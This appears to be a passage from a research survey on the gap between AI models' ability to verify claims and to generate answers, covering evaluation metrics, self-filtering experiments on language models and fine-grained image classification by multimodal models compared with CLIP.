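The area can also understate how well a verifier distinguishes true from false claims about each individual image. Suppose its scores for the true and the false claim are 0.9 and 0.7 on sharp photographs, and 0.4 and 0.2 on blurred ones. The true claim scores higher on every image, but a true claim about a blurred photograph scores lower than a false claim about a sharp one, so with equal numbers of sharp and blurred photographs the area is only 75%. The share of images on which the true claim scores higher measures how well the verifier chooses between names for one photograph. The area matters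 more to someone who has to apply a single threshold to a whole collection.

### What happens when most claims are true

People who use a verifier rarely send it equal numbers of true and false claims. Davidson and colleagues build the mix into their formulas. They write a fact as a subject $x$, a relation $r$ and a correct answer $y^*$, such as France, capital and Paris. For an image, $x$ could be the photograph and $r$ the kind of label the question asks for. The generation utility of a model $m$ is the average probability that it gives the correct answer:

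$$U_G=\mathbb{E}\big[P_m(y=y^*\mid x,r)\big].$$

For verification, let $\alpha$ be the share of claims that are false and $\tilde y$ a wrong answer. If 1 stands for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the verification utility is

$$U_V=\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,P_m(1\mid x,r,y^*)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y}\big[P_m(0\mid x,r,\tilde y)\big]\Big].$$

In terms of the two rates, this is $(1-\alpha)t+\alpha(1-f)$, the accuracy one would expect with that mix of claims. With their correction for always giving the more common verdict, this becomes

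$$U_V'=U_V-\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha).$$

If 10% of the claims are false, a model that accepts everything has a $U_V$ of 0.9 and a $U_V'$ of zero. GPT 5.4's rates on the basketball scores would give

$$U_V=0.9\times0.80+0.1\times0.88=0.808,$$

and so a $U_V'$ of −0.092. It rejects most of the wrong scores, but also a fifth of the correct ones, which are nine times as common. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the same rates give a $U_V'$ of +0.34. The corrected score is positive only when between about 19% and 87% of the claims are false.

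Verdicts can still be useful when $U_V'$ is negative. If 10% of claims were false, 98.4% of the scores that GPT 5.4 accepted would be correct, compared with 90% before checking. The measure weights every mistake equally, which may not suit someone who can easily replace a rejected claim but would be harmed by a false one.

Other common measures handle a habit of agreement badly. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of verdicts for that class that are right) and recall (the share of the class that the judge finds). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims. Suppose 60.8% of the claims are true and a judge accepts all of them. Its accuracy is 60.8%. For true claims, its precision is 0.608 and its recall is 1, so the F1 score is

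$$\frac{2\times0.608\times1}{0.608+1}=0.756.$$

For false claims the F1 score is zero, because the judge never finds one. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.378.

A judge that flips a coin would get 50% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 0.494 on the same claims. Its accuracy is lower than that of the judge that always agrees and its macro-F1 is higher, but neither judge's verdicts carry any information about which claims are true. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50%. Changing a judge from constant agreement to random guessing would raise macro-F1 by nearly 0.12.

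Collot and colleagues describe a less extreme case, with two judges and 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Judge A found 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses, while Judge B found 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has higher accuracy (90% versus 85%) and macro-F1 (0.71 versus 0.68), but A has higher balanced accuracy (81% versus 75%).

Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge because they want to compare how often different models break the rule. In 100,000 simulated comparisons of this kind, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. Someone who only wanted the fewest wrong verdicts on those 1,000 responses would still choose B, which made 105 mistakes to A's 153.

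### Measuring the gap by filtering a model's answers

Song and colleagues define the gap as the gain from filtering or reweighting a model's own answers. To measure it, they had a model write 128 answers to each question and give each answer one verdict or score. They kept either the answers above a fixed score or a fixed top share of the answers, then subtracted the accuracy of all the answers from the accuracy of those they kept.

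Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers to one question is correct. If the verifier's acceptance rates are $t$ for correct answers and $f$ for wrong ones, then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}-p=\frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

The numerator contains Youden's $J$, so the gap is positive whenever balanced accuracy is above 50% and the model's answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Its size is another matter. The next table applies one verifier, with the basketball rates of $t=0.80$ and $f=0.12$, to answers of different quality:

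| Answers correct before filtering | Balanced accuracy | Corrected utility $U_V'$ | Answers correct after filtering | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | −0.03 | 42.6% | 32.6 points |
| 50% | 84% | +0.34 | 87.0% | 37.0 points |
| 90% | 84% | −0.09 | 98.4% | 8.4 points |

The gain is small in the last row because there is little left to improve. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain for each question by the largest gain possible. The relative gap would be 0.36, 0.74 and 0.84 in the three rows.

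The best verifier for filtering may also not be the one with the highest balanced accuracy. A strict verifier that accepts 10% of the correct answers and 1% of the wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 54.5%, barely above chance. Yet if half the answers are correct to begin with, about 91% of those it accepts will be correct. A more lenient verifier, with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.3$, has a balanced accuracy of 80% but raises the share of correct answers only to 75%. Filtering can still work when the verifier rejects many correct answers, as long as some remain, but a person who asks about a single correct label gets the wrong answer if the verifier rejects it.

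The filtering measure also needs a classifier whose answers vary for the same photograph. If the classifier always gives the same name, the gap is zero, even if the verifier recognises every wrong name. The verifier that accepts every claim about sharp photographs and rejects every claim about blurred ones also gains nothing from filtering, because it treats all names for one photograph alike. A yes/no test with paired claims can measure verification even when the classifier always repeats its answer. The filtering gap instead measures how much the model could gain from checking the answers it actually produces.

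For a model that checks itself, Davidson and colleagues use the model's own wrong answers as the false claims and set the share of false claims to the model's error rate, $1-U_G$. They then subtract $U_G$ from the resulting verification utility. This version doesn't correct for verifiers that always give the same verdict, so a model that names 40% of birds correctly and rejects every claim would have a verification utility of 0.6 and a positive gap of 20 points. Song and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because a verifier that gives every answer the same score leaves the accuracy of the answers unchanged.

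*RankAlign* (2025) offers a further definition of the gap, based on consistency. For each candidate answer, it compares the model's log-odds of producing the answer with its log-odds of saying "yes" when asked to validate it. The gap is a weak correlation between the two, and the paper's training method tries to make the two rankings agree. The rankings can agree and still be wrong, as when a model shown a Laysan albatross ranks "gull" above "Laysan albatross" both when producing answers and when validating them.

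### Where the false claims come from

The same score can mean different things depending on how the experimenter chose the false claims.

| Source of the false claims | Question that the score answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Can the verifier rule out names that plainly do not fit? | Coarse recognition is enough |
| Similar labels | Can it tell a class from its lookalikes? | Some "false" claims may be true |
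| The model's own errors | Can it catch the mistakes it makes itself? | Each model faces different claims |
| Other models' errors | Can it check the work of other systems? | The result depends on which systems supplied the errors |

POPE uses simple questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", but a model's score can depend on which absent objects the questions mention. *RePOPE* (2025) describes the most common version as having 500 photographs, each with three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects may be random, the most frequent ones in the dataset, or those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. A model that expects a fork wherever there is a plate may do well with random objects and badly with the last kind, so the difference between the two scores measures how far it relies on which objects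 usually appear together.

Rayeed and colleagues varied the difficulty of their animal pairs in a similar way, using an image encoder to measure how alike the photographs looked. In the easy pairs, photographs of the same animal looked alike and photographs of different animals did not, while in the hard pairs this was reversed. For Grevy's zebras, the average $d'$ was 1.35 on easy pairs and 0.39 on random ones. On hard pairs, 17 of the 18 models had a negative $d'$, meaning they reported a match more often for photographs of different animals than for photographs of the same animal. The models also reported a match more often as the pairs got harder, so the choice of pairs affected the criterion as well as sensitivity.

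The models used information from the images despite their negative $d'$ here, but they relied on overall resemblance, which the experimenters had deliberately made misleading. MegaDescriptor, a system built to re-identify animals, also scored below zero on the hard pairs. Such a test exposes shortcuts well but is a poor predictor of how often a verifier will fail on ordinary photographs.

A model's own errors are the right source of claims for a study of self-checking, since these are the claims the model would have to check. They are less suitable for ranking verifiers. A strong classifier makes fewer errors, and the rest tend to be harder to detect. It may therefore accept a larger share of its own errors than a weak classifier does, even if it is the better verifier on any common set of claims. The experimenter also has to add the correct label as a second claim about each misnamed image.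 Otherwise all the true claims come from images the model named correctly.

Researchers can compare verifiers on the same claims by having them judge errors from other models. Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from six models and had each model judge all of them without being told which model wrote each one, producing 122,364 verdicts. Since all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a false acceptance. The design can distinguish between a verifier that accepts nearly everything, a generator whose mistakes are unusually convincing, and any extra tendency of a model to accept its own mistakes.

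A set of only wrong answers can't show whether that extra tendency is specific to errors, since a model might favor everything it wrote. Jin and colleagues therefore built a second set of 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong for each model on each dataset. If a verifier favors its own answers equally in both halves, it has a general preference for its own work. Only a stronger preference among the wrong answers suggests that it has particular trouble detecting its own mistakes.

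### What a study has to report

Readers can interpret a reported gap only if the study gives them:

- the classifier's accuracy, the number of classes and the rule for matching its answers to the labels;
- the source of the false claims and the share of all claims that are true;
- the false acceptance and false rejection rates, separately for images the classifier named correctly and images it missed;
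- the share of images on which the verifier judged both the true and the false claim correctly;
- the verifier's exact prompt, any threshold and the data used to choose it, and the treatment of replies without a clear verdict;
- the definition of the gap, the score that guessing or a constant answer would get, and the statistical uncertainty.

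## Do language models check text answers better than they produce them?

The idea that a model can judge an answer it could not have produced comes mostly from work on text. Several general arguments support it, but each applies to only some kinds of question.

### Reasons to expect that checking is easier

The best-known argument that checking is easier than producing comes from complexity theory. Solving a large Sudoku may require trying many combinations, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and block. For every problem in the class NP, each "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. For problems in the class P, a computer can also find the answer that quickly. Most researchers believe that some NP problems lie outside P, although nobody has proved it.

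If they are right, finding a solution can take vastly more work than checking one. But the theory assumes a checker that never makes a mistake, and a language model may make one when checking the rows and columns. The theory also assumes that the answer comes with something to check. Nothing in a proposed basketball score indicates whether it is right, so the model has to know the score already.

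When a problem has a single right answer, a model can check a proposed answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the results, so checking never has to take much more work than solving. However, a model that reads a proposed solution may accept it instead of working out its own. And when many answers are right, as in most programming tasks, two solutions can differ without either being wrong.

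For facts, checking and producing answers are usually compared to recognition and recall in human memory. Davidson and colleagues cite psychological theories in which these rely on related but partly distinct mechanisms. They also cite a result from statistical learning theory that learning the boundary between two categories is generally easier than learning everything about their members. For example, a program can learn to tell French from Spanish by a handful of common words long before it can write a sentence in either. A model's ability to check answers can therefore differ from its ability to produce them, but we can't infer from this how well it will reject a plausible wrong answer, which may also seem familiar.

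Finally, a verdict is a single choice, while a long answer offers many chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole solution right only 54% of the time. But a verifier that has to follow the same 20 steps can also miss a mistake in any of them, so the argument is strongest when the verifier can test the result without retracing the steps, as with a completed Sudoku.

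### Reasons to expect that checking can be harder

Checking can be harder than producing when the producer can pick an easy case but the checker has to handle any case. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. Similarly, a computer can easily multiply two large primes, but with known methods, confirming that a large number is the product of exactly two primes takes about as much work as factoring it.

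The usual reply is that the checker can also be selective. A customer who wants a program that stops can reject any program she can't follow and ask for a simpler one, or ask the programmer for a proof. She will turn down some good programs, but this matters little if the programmer can write another. So although the counterexamples show that no checker can judge every proposal correctly, they don't show that a customer who accepts only clear cases will end up with a bad program.

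This reply is weaker when someone is trying to deceive the checker. An attacker can hide a flaw in one line of a program, while the checker has to examine every line. A flaw is often easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, but confirming that none remain is much harder. Honest mistakes can also be hard to spot. Mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the error.

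The reply also requires an alternative that is easier to check. A basketball game has only one correct score, so a checker that rejects it as doubtful can't ask for a clearer version. The same is true of the species name for a photograph. Rejecting doubtful answers can still help when a model has sampled many answers and some correct ones remain.

### Filtering a model's own answers

In 2024, Song and colleagues measured how much models gain from this kind of filtering. They tested models from the Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2, Qwen-2.5, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Yi-1.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. These models are now old. They were all "base" models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Song and colleagues chose base models because later training can already include self-improvement, which would confound the results.

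On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, filtering usually raised accuracy by a few percentage points. The gain depended heavily on how the model checked its answers. It could assign a probability to the word "Correct", write out its reasoning and then give a verdict, or compare answers in pairs in a knockout tournament. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five Qwen-1.5 models. For the probability method, it shows the result of keeping the top fifth of the answers to each question.

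| Model size | Accuracy before filtering | Probability of "Correct" | Verdict after reasoning | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | +7.4 | +4.1 | +3.6 |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | −5.6 | +1.8 | +3.2 |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | −2.0 | +3.1 | −1.0 |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | +4.8 | +3.6 | +6.4 |

The 14-billion-parameter model assigned higher probabilities of "Correct" to worse answers, so keeping only the fifth of answers it scored highest lowered its accuracy to 58.3%. Filtering raised the same model's accuracy when it reasoned before giving a verdict. A negative gap can therefore come from how the experimenter asks for the verdict, even when the model has useful information about which answers are right.

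Song and colleagues report mixed results for small models, although they conclude that such models cannot improve themselves in this way. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a negative gap in six of the eight settings they report. The smallest Qwen-2 model, which is the same size, had a positive gap in seven of the eight, as did the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, although most of those positive gaps were below one point.

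They also report that the relative gap, which is the gain divided by the largest possible gain, grows with the computation used in training. When the Qwen-1.5 models rated answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose from about zero in the smallest model to 15% in the largest, with a dip at 7 billion parameters. The absolute gap showed no clear trend. The relative gap also increases with the share of answers that were right to begin with, so its rise doesn't prove that larger models are better verifiers.

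A test in which one model checked another's answers provides better evidence. Larger verifiers produced larger gains for a given generator, but the gain from a given verifier shrank as the generator became more capable. Song and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to errors that are harder to detect, although a stronger generator also leaves less room for improvement.

The checking methods often disagreed about which answers were good, so combining them usually helped. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the best single method in one comparison added 4.7 points, while keeping only the answers that passed three methods added 5.5. Repeating the process helped less. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on the accepted answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied, perhaps because training reinforced wrong answers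 that had passed the check. Variety did not fall when the researchers filtered with the true answers instead.

Smaller language models could not reliably check Sudoku solutions, even though Sudoku should be an ideal case for the argument from complexity theory. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on 288 four-by-four puzzles, where a checker only has to examine four rows, four columns and four blocks. Models with up to 7 billion parameters solved at most about 2% of the puzzles and gained nothing from checking. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, and filtering raised this to 25.8%.

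On factual questions, by contrast, filtering never raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point, and it often lowered accuracy slightly. The models answered between 6% and 46% of 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, and that verification adds little in either case.

Lu and colleagues later found a similar difference between kinds of task, with checking producing larger gains in logic and mathematics than in factual recall. *Beyond Solving*, apparently the same study under another title, covers 37 models and nine benchmarks. Lu and colleagues also advise against using a strong reasoning model to check its own answers, because training a model to reason did little to increase its gains from self-checking.

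### Teaching models invented facts

Davidson and colleagues argue that the factual gap exists only while a model has been trained on a fact too few times to produce it reliably. Nobody knows how often a given fact appeared in a commercial model's training data, so they invented 150 facts and trained models on them. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. The test questions, which were not in the training data, asked the models either to name the answer or to judge a proposed one.

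The experiment covered Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, each in a small version (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion). Davidson and colleagues tested the models after every pass through the training sentences. They asked about each answer twice, once whether it was correct and once whether it was incorrect, so that a model could not do well by always agreeing.

In all eight models, verification improved before generation. For a time, a model could recognise facts at well above chance while almost never producing them. The gap usually closed with more training, although generation never fully caught up in the smallest Phi-4 model. Re-solving the question can't explain the above-chance verification, because a model that never produces the right answer could reach at most 50% accuracy that way.

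Models also lost the ability to produce the facts sooner than the ability to recognise them. When Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and then levelled off. Verification stayed higher in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

Davidson and colleagues then replaced the answer to each fact in the training sentences. The models soon produced the new answer and stopped producing the old one, but when asked to judge the two answers, they accepted both. The new sentences did not state that the old answer had become false. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and expect it to be common, since news of a change rarely includes an explicit retraction of the old information.

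The two accepted answers are further evidence against re-solving, because a model that compared each claim with its current answer would have rejected the old one. They also show a weakness of recognition, since the model may be accepting any pair of names it has seen together, whether or not the pair is still correct. The false claims in the appendix would not reveal this, because they pair the invented answer with something real, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model can reject that claim because it has never seen the two names together. A harder test would use a wrong cure that had appeared in training alongside the same invented disease.

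### Tests on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, the newest models in any of these studies. They could not control these models' training, so they compared facts that the web covers to different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of professional basketball games and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They made false claims by changing share index values by up to 2%, basketball scores by up to ten points and two of the five lottery numbers by up to 20.

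For poorly covered facts, the models could neither produce nor recognise the answer. With more coverage, they began to recognise answers they could not yet produce, and for the best-covered facts they did both well. They reached this last stage earlier for share prices than for basketball, and never fully reached it for lottery numbers. The experiments with invented facts would predict this order.

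Averaged over the three datasets, however, the results are weaker evidence for a gap than they first appear. The table gives the averages Davidson and colleagues report for models set to low reasoning. The last column adds the limit for re-solving, which is halfway between generation accuracy and 100%.

| Model | Correct answers produced | Balanced accuracy as verifier | Raw difference | Limit for re-solving |
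|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 points | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | 33 points | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | 39 points | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 points | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 points | 68% |

Five of the six models score within two points of the limit. Davidson and colleagues report that the gap widens in smaller models, but they measure it as the raw difference, which includes the 50% a model would score by guessing. GPT 5.4 Nano has the largest raw difference, even though it verifies worse than chance.

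The models accepted more false claims than strict re-solvers, which would have rejected nearly all of them. GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of the true claims and rejected only 64% of the false ones. A model that could produce 45% of the facts, judged claims about them correctly, and accepted two-thirds of the other claims would get almost the same rates. The averages can therefore be explained without any ability to recognise facts that the model can't produce.

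Such an ability may still exist for particular facts. GPT 5.4 exceeded the limit by nine points on the basketball games from around 2013. Since its overall average was almost exactly at the limit, it must have fallen below it on other facts.

Refusals also affect the comparison because they count as failures to generate. GPT 5.4 Nano declined most requests for less well-covered facts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often declined to give lottery numbers, but no model refused to verify. Part of the raw difference may therefore reflect caution about answering. If a model sometimes declined when it could have answered correctly, its true limit for re-solving would be higher than the table shows.

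More reasoning did not help the models produce more facts, and it made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept claims, whether true or false. With medium reasoning, GPT 5.4 accepted 90% of true claims (up from 82%) and rejected 61% of false ones (down from 64%). GPT 5.4 Mini changed more, accepting 91% of true claims (up from 71%) and rejecting 43% of false ones (down from 54%). Some of the reasoning had little to do with the facts. In one published example, the reasoning treated a set of lottery numbers as correct because statements in such prompts often match the record.

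Another test used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States, to look for the multi-verse state. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten, and they did worst with songs from only one week away. This fits the results with invented facts, where models accepted an answer that had been correct at another time.

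### Why filtering failed on trivia questions

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia because the models had already seen those facts often enough for their ability to answer and their ability to check answers to converge. This may be true of some questions, but even the best model got more than half wrong, so it can't have mastered the whole set. The explanation would be more plausible if each model knew some of the facts thoroughly and the rest barely at all.

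The two groups also tested different false claims. The filtering experiments used the model's own wrong answers, while the others used claims with altered values. A model that wrongly gives 1975 as a song's release year may easily reject 1962 but still accept 1975 every time. It would then do well on altered values and gain nothing from filtering.

The checking method may also have mattered. For the trivia questions, Song and colleagues report only results from the probability of the word "Correct", which was the less stable method on mathematics. Davidson and colleagues used assistant-trained models and had them reason before each verdict. The Davidson results show that a gap can exist on factual questions, but not whether a model can use it to filter its own answers. A direct test would have the same models judge both altered facts and their own mistakes about those facts.

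### Which answers are hard to check

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that the source of the errors had a large effect. They had 15 models solve 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. Each model then judged answers from all 15. For each problem, the researchers chose four correct and four wrong answers from each model where possible. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it on average.

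Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers when the problems were easier, but the share of wrong answers they rejected did not vary consistently with difficulty. One likely reason is that many verifiers worked out their own answer and rejected anything that differed from it. For example, GPT-4o rejected the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B's correct answer of one third to a probability problem that models solved only 7.5% of the time.

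A verifier that re-solves problems does worse than guessing on those it always gets wrong. It rejects every correct answer, and with three options it also accepts half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is only 25%. With ten options it accepts a smaller share of the wrong answers, and its balanced accuracy is 44%. Zhou and colleagues give the same explanation for why verifiers scored below 50% on the hardest reasoning problems, some of which had only three options.

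Stronger generators made mistakes that were much harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared generators on the same problems, so harder questions alone don't explain the difference. In their examples, weak models contradicted themselves, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. Errors in the reference answers could also explain some of the difference. If the reference is wrong, a strong model is more likely to give the right answer, and the experiment counts it as an error when a verifier accepts that answer.

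Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at verifying answers. On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved steadily with solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% even as the verifiers became better at solving them. A model that could solve half of these problems might reach 75% by solving the problems itself, so the best verifiers may not have been making full use of their ability.

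Filtering answers with GPT-4o as the verifier reduced the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger, better-performing Gemma2-27B from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points on fairly easy mathematics problems. Filtering helped the strongest generators much less. Replacing a small verifier with GPT-4o made little difference to them, because both verifiers accepted many of the generators' mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the study with two models that write long chains of reasoning, the thinking versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. These models rejected wrong answers more often as problems became easier, which the other verifiers did not do consistently. But like the other verifiers, they were worse at detecting mistakes made by strong generators.

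### When verification is less accurate than solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) reports that models are often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same problems. This held for multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they often missed a small error in an otherwise correct solution. They judged more accurately when given explicit criteria.

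This result is more surprising than it may seem. If half of the claims are true, a model that solves 80% of problems could judge up to 90% of the claims correctly by solving each problem itself and comparing answers. If it judges only 75% correctly, it would have done better to find its own solution before considering the proposed one. A proposed solution may therefore mislead a model that could have solved the problem unaided.

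That comparison assumes that the model's own mistakes rarely match the wrong solutions it has to judge. The result in *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* is therefore easiest to interpret when an experimenter has planted the error in a solution, because a capable solver would usually reach a different answer.

### Whether the results conflict

The studies used different claims and different proportions of true and false ones:

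| Study and task | Source of the false claims | Share of claims that are false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, mathematics | The generator's own errors | The generator's error rate | Filtering usually helps by a few points |
| Song and colleagues, trivia | The generator's own errors | The generator's error rate | Filtering adds almost nothing |
| Davidson and colleagues, invented facts | Invented answers attached to real things | Half | Models recognise facts before they can produce them |
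| Davidson and colleagues, historical records | True values with small changes | Half | Better than re-solving for some facts, but not on average |
| Zhou and colleagues, three kinds of problem | Errors from 15 models | Half where possible | Results range from below chance to high accuracy |

Most of these results are compatible. A model can recognise a fact it can't produce and still accept its own mistakes about other facts. It can also catch a weak model's errors in mathematics and miss those of a strong one. The clearest disagreement is about why filtering fails on trivia. The existing experiments can't settle it because they did not use the same models, claims and methods of checking.

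A model can verify less accurately than it solves and still gain from checking its own work. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems, accepts 95% of correct solutions and accepts 45% of wrong ones. On a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, its verdicts are right 75% of the time, five points below its solving accuracy. When it judges its own answers, 80% of which are correct, the same acceptance rates make its verdicts right 87% of the time. Keeping only the answers it accepts raises the share that are correct from 80% to 89%.

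## How poorly do multimodal models classify images, and why?

A model can get a low classification score even when it recognises the objects. Its answer may be true but too general, it may use a name that is not on the list of classes, or the reference label may be wrong. These cases affect verification differently.

### How far multimodal models trail CLIP

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared ten multimodal models with CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP's image and text encoders together so that a photograph and its caption produce similar vectors. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a guinea pig", and picks the closest match. EVA-G is a larger model of the same kind.

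| Model | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Flowers (102) | Cars (196) | Caltech objects (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no list of classes | 22.8% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 47.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, with list | list too long | 10.2% | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with list | 60.6% | 79.9% | 58.2% | 94.2% |
| CLIP-L, with list | 74.8% | 76.0% | 77.5% | 95.8% |
| EVA-G, with list | 79.2% | 81.0% | 90.2% | 97.9% |

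GPT-4 Turbo beat CLIP-L on flowers but fell well behind on ImageNet and cars. The result for LLaVA-1.5 is more surprising, because CLIP-L is its image encoder. The encoder alone correctly classified three-quarters of the ImageNet photographs, while the complete model named less than a quarter without a list of labels to choose from. The zero for cars is partly due to the scoring, which required an answer to contain the whole label, including the make, model and year.

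These models are now old, but the gap persisted in later ones. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) tested 15 models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ImageNet, flowers, pets and food. Each question had five options, including four wrong ones selected by a separate CLIP model to be as hard as possible. Molmo scored 68.4%, compared with 86.7% for its own image encoder. The best model, Qwen2-VL, scored 87.9%, only 4.6 points below its encoder. Performance on general questions about images did not reliably predict these scores. CogVLM and LLaVA-NeXT-13B did about equally well on such questions but scored 77.3% and 58.1% on classification.

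Models also classify less accurately when the categories are finer. When Yu and colleagues gave InternVL3 multiple-choice questions about bird photographs, it identified the class (bird or insect, for example) correctly 99.8% of the time, the genus 90.8% of the time and the species 61.2% of the time.

Larger commercial models also struggle with species. In *RealBirdID*, Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) asked models "What is the species of this bird?" about photographs covering 3,442 species, without giving them a list. GPT-5 named the species correctly for 10.4% of the photographs and the genus for 45.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.7% and 52.8%. BioCLIP, a CLIP model for biology, got 17.0% of the species right, but it had the advantage of choosing from a list. Even 10% is hundreds of times better than guessing at random among so many species.

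Yu and colleagues included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in their 2026 tests and still concluded that multimodal models are inadequate at recognising fine categories. Frontier models released since then may do better, but there seem to be no published scores of this kind for them.

### Explanations for the gap

Zhang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Rewording the question changed ImageNet accuracy by only about three points. Giving the models fewer classes to choose from narrowed the gap more. LLaVA trailed CLIP by 46 points with 100 ImageNet classes and by 6 points with two, though even with two it made about 24 times as many mistakes.

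A change in how the researchers read the model's answer had a larger effect. Instead of letting LLaVA write a name, they calculated the probability it gave to each of the 1,000 class names and took the highest. This raised its accuracy from 22.8% to 35.3%. They then corrected for names that the model favors whatever the picture shows. If $P(c\mid I,q)$ is the probability of class name $c$ given the image and the question, and $P(c\mid q)$ is its probability given the question alone, the corrected score is

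$$s(c)=\lambda\,P(c\mid I,q)+(1-\lambda)\,P(c\mid q).$$

With $\lambda=2$, a name whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.30 when the model sees the image scores 0.55, while a name whose probability is 0.35 with or without the image scores 0.35. The correction raised LLaVA's accuracy on ImageNet to 47.6%. LLaVA had named no cars correctly, but choosing the name with the highest uncorrected probability got 18.2% right, and choosing the one with the highest corrected score got 48.8% right. LLaVA therefore had information about many objects it had failed to name, and the researchers extracted it without further training.

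They next checked whether the language model loses visual information as it processes the image. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the label from a model's internal vectors while the model stays fixed. The probe identified 77.1% of the ImageNet photographs from the last layer of LLaVA. A similar classifier on the encoder alone reached 85.2%, so most of the information had survived.

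Training LLaVA to write ImageNet class names raised its accuracy to 85.7%, even when the training changed only the connector. Neither the design of the model nor the need to answer in words prevents good classification.

The remaining explanation was the training data. LLaVA identified 82.7% of the photographs from ImageNet classes that appeared more than 10,000 times in its multimodal training data, but only 3.0% from classes that appeared fewer than ten times. CLIP-L's accuracy showed no such pattern, and the pattern in LLaVA disappeared after training on ImageNet, which suggests that the frequent classes were not simply easier to recognise. LLaVA could also learn classes from captions that mentioned their names. Its accuracy on flowers reached 92.0% after training on such captions and 97.6% after training on classification questions.

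### What the probing result means for verification

The probing result makes an advantage in verification possible, because a claim supplies the name that the model fails to produce.

But unlike LLaVA, the probe learned from labelled photographs which vectors belong to which class. Someone who has never heard of a Laysan albatross might sort photographs of two albatross species into separate piles, and someone else who knows the names could then label the piles. The probe is like the second person. Its score of 77.1% shows that LLaVA's vectors differ between classes, but not that LLaVA connects those differences with the right names. A verifier needs that connection because the claim identifies the class only by name.

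Yu and colleagues found some evidence that this connection can be weak when they tested Bagel, a model that both interprets and generates images. A linear probe on Bagel's features identified 82.4% of real bird photographs, but only 36.6% of the pictures Bagel generated from species names. The drop may come partly from Bagel's limited ability to generate images, and partly because it hasn't learned what the named species look like.

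Checking a name also requires the model to identify the relevant features in the image. InternVL3 correctly answered 58% of questions about the color of a bird's belly, 30% about the color of its wings and 10% about the shape of its tail. A model could have learned that a Laysan albatross has a white belly and still be unable to use this to test a claim that an image shows one.

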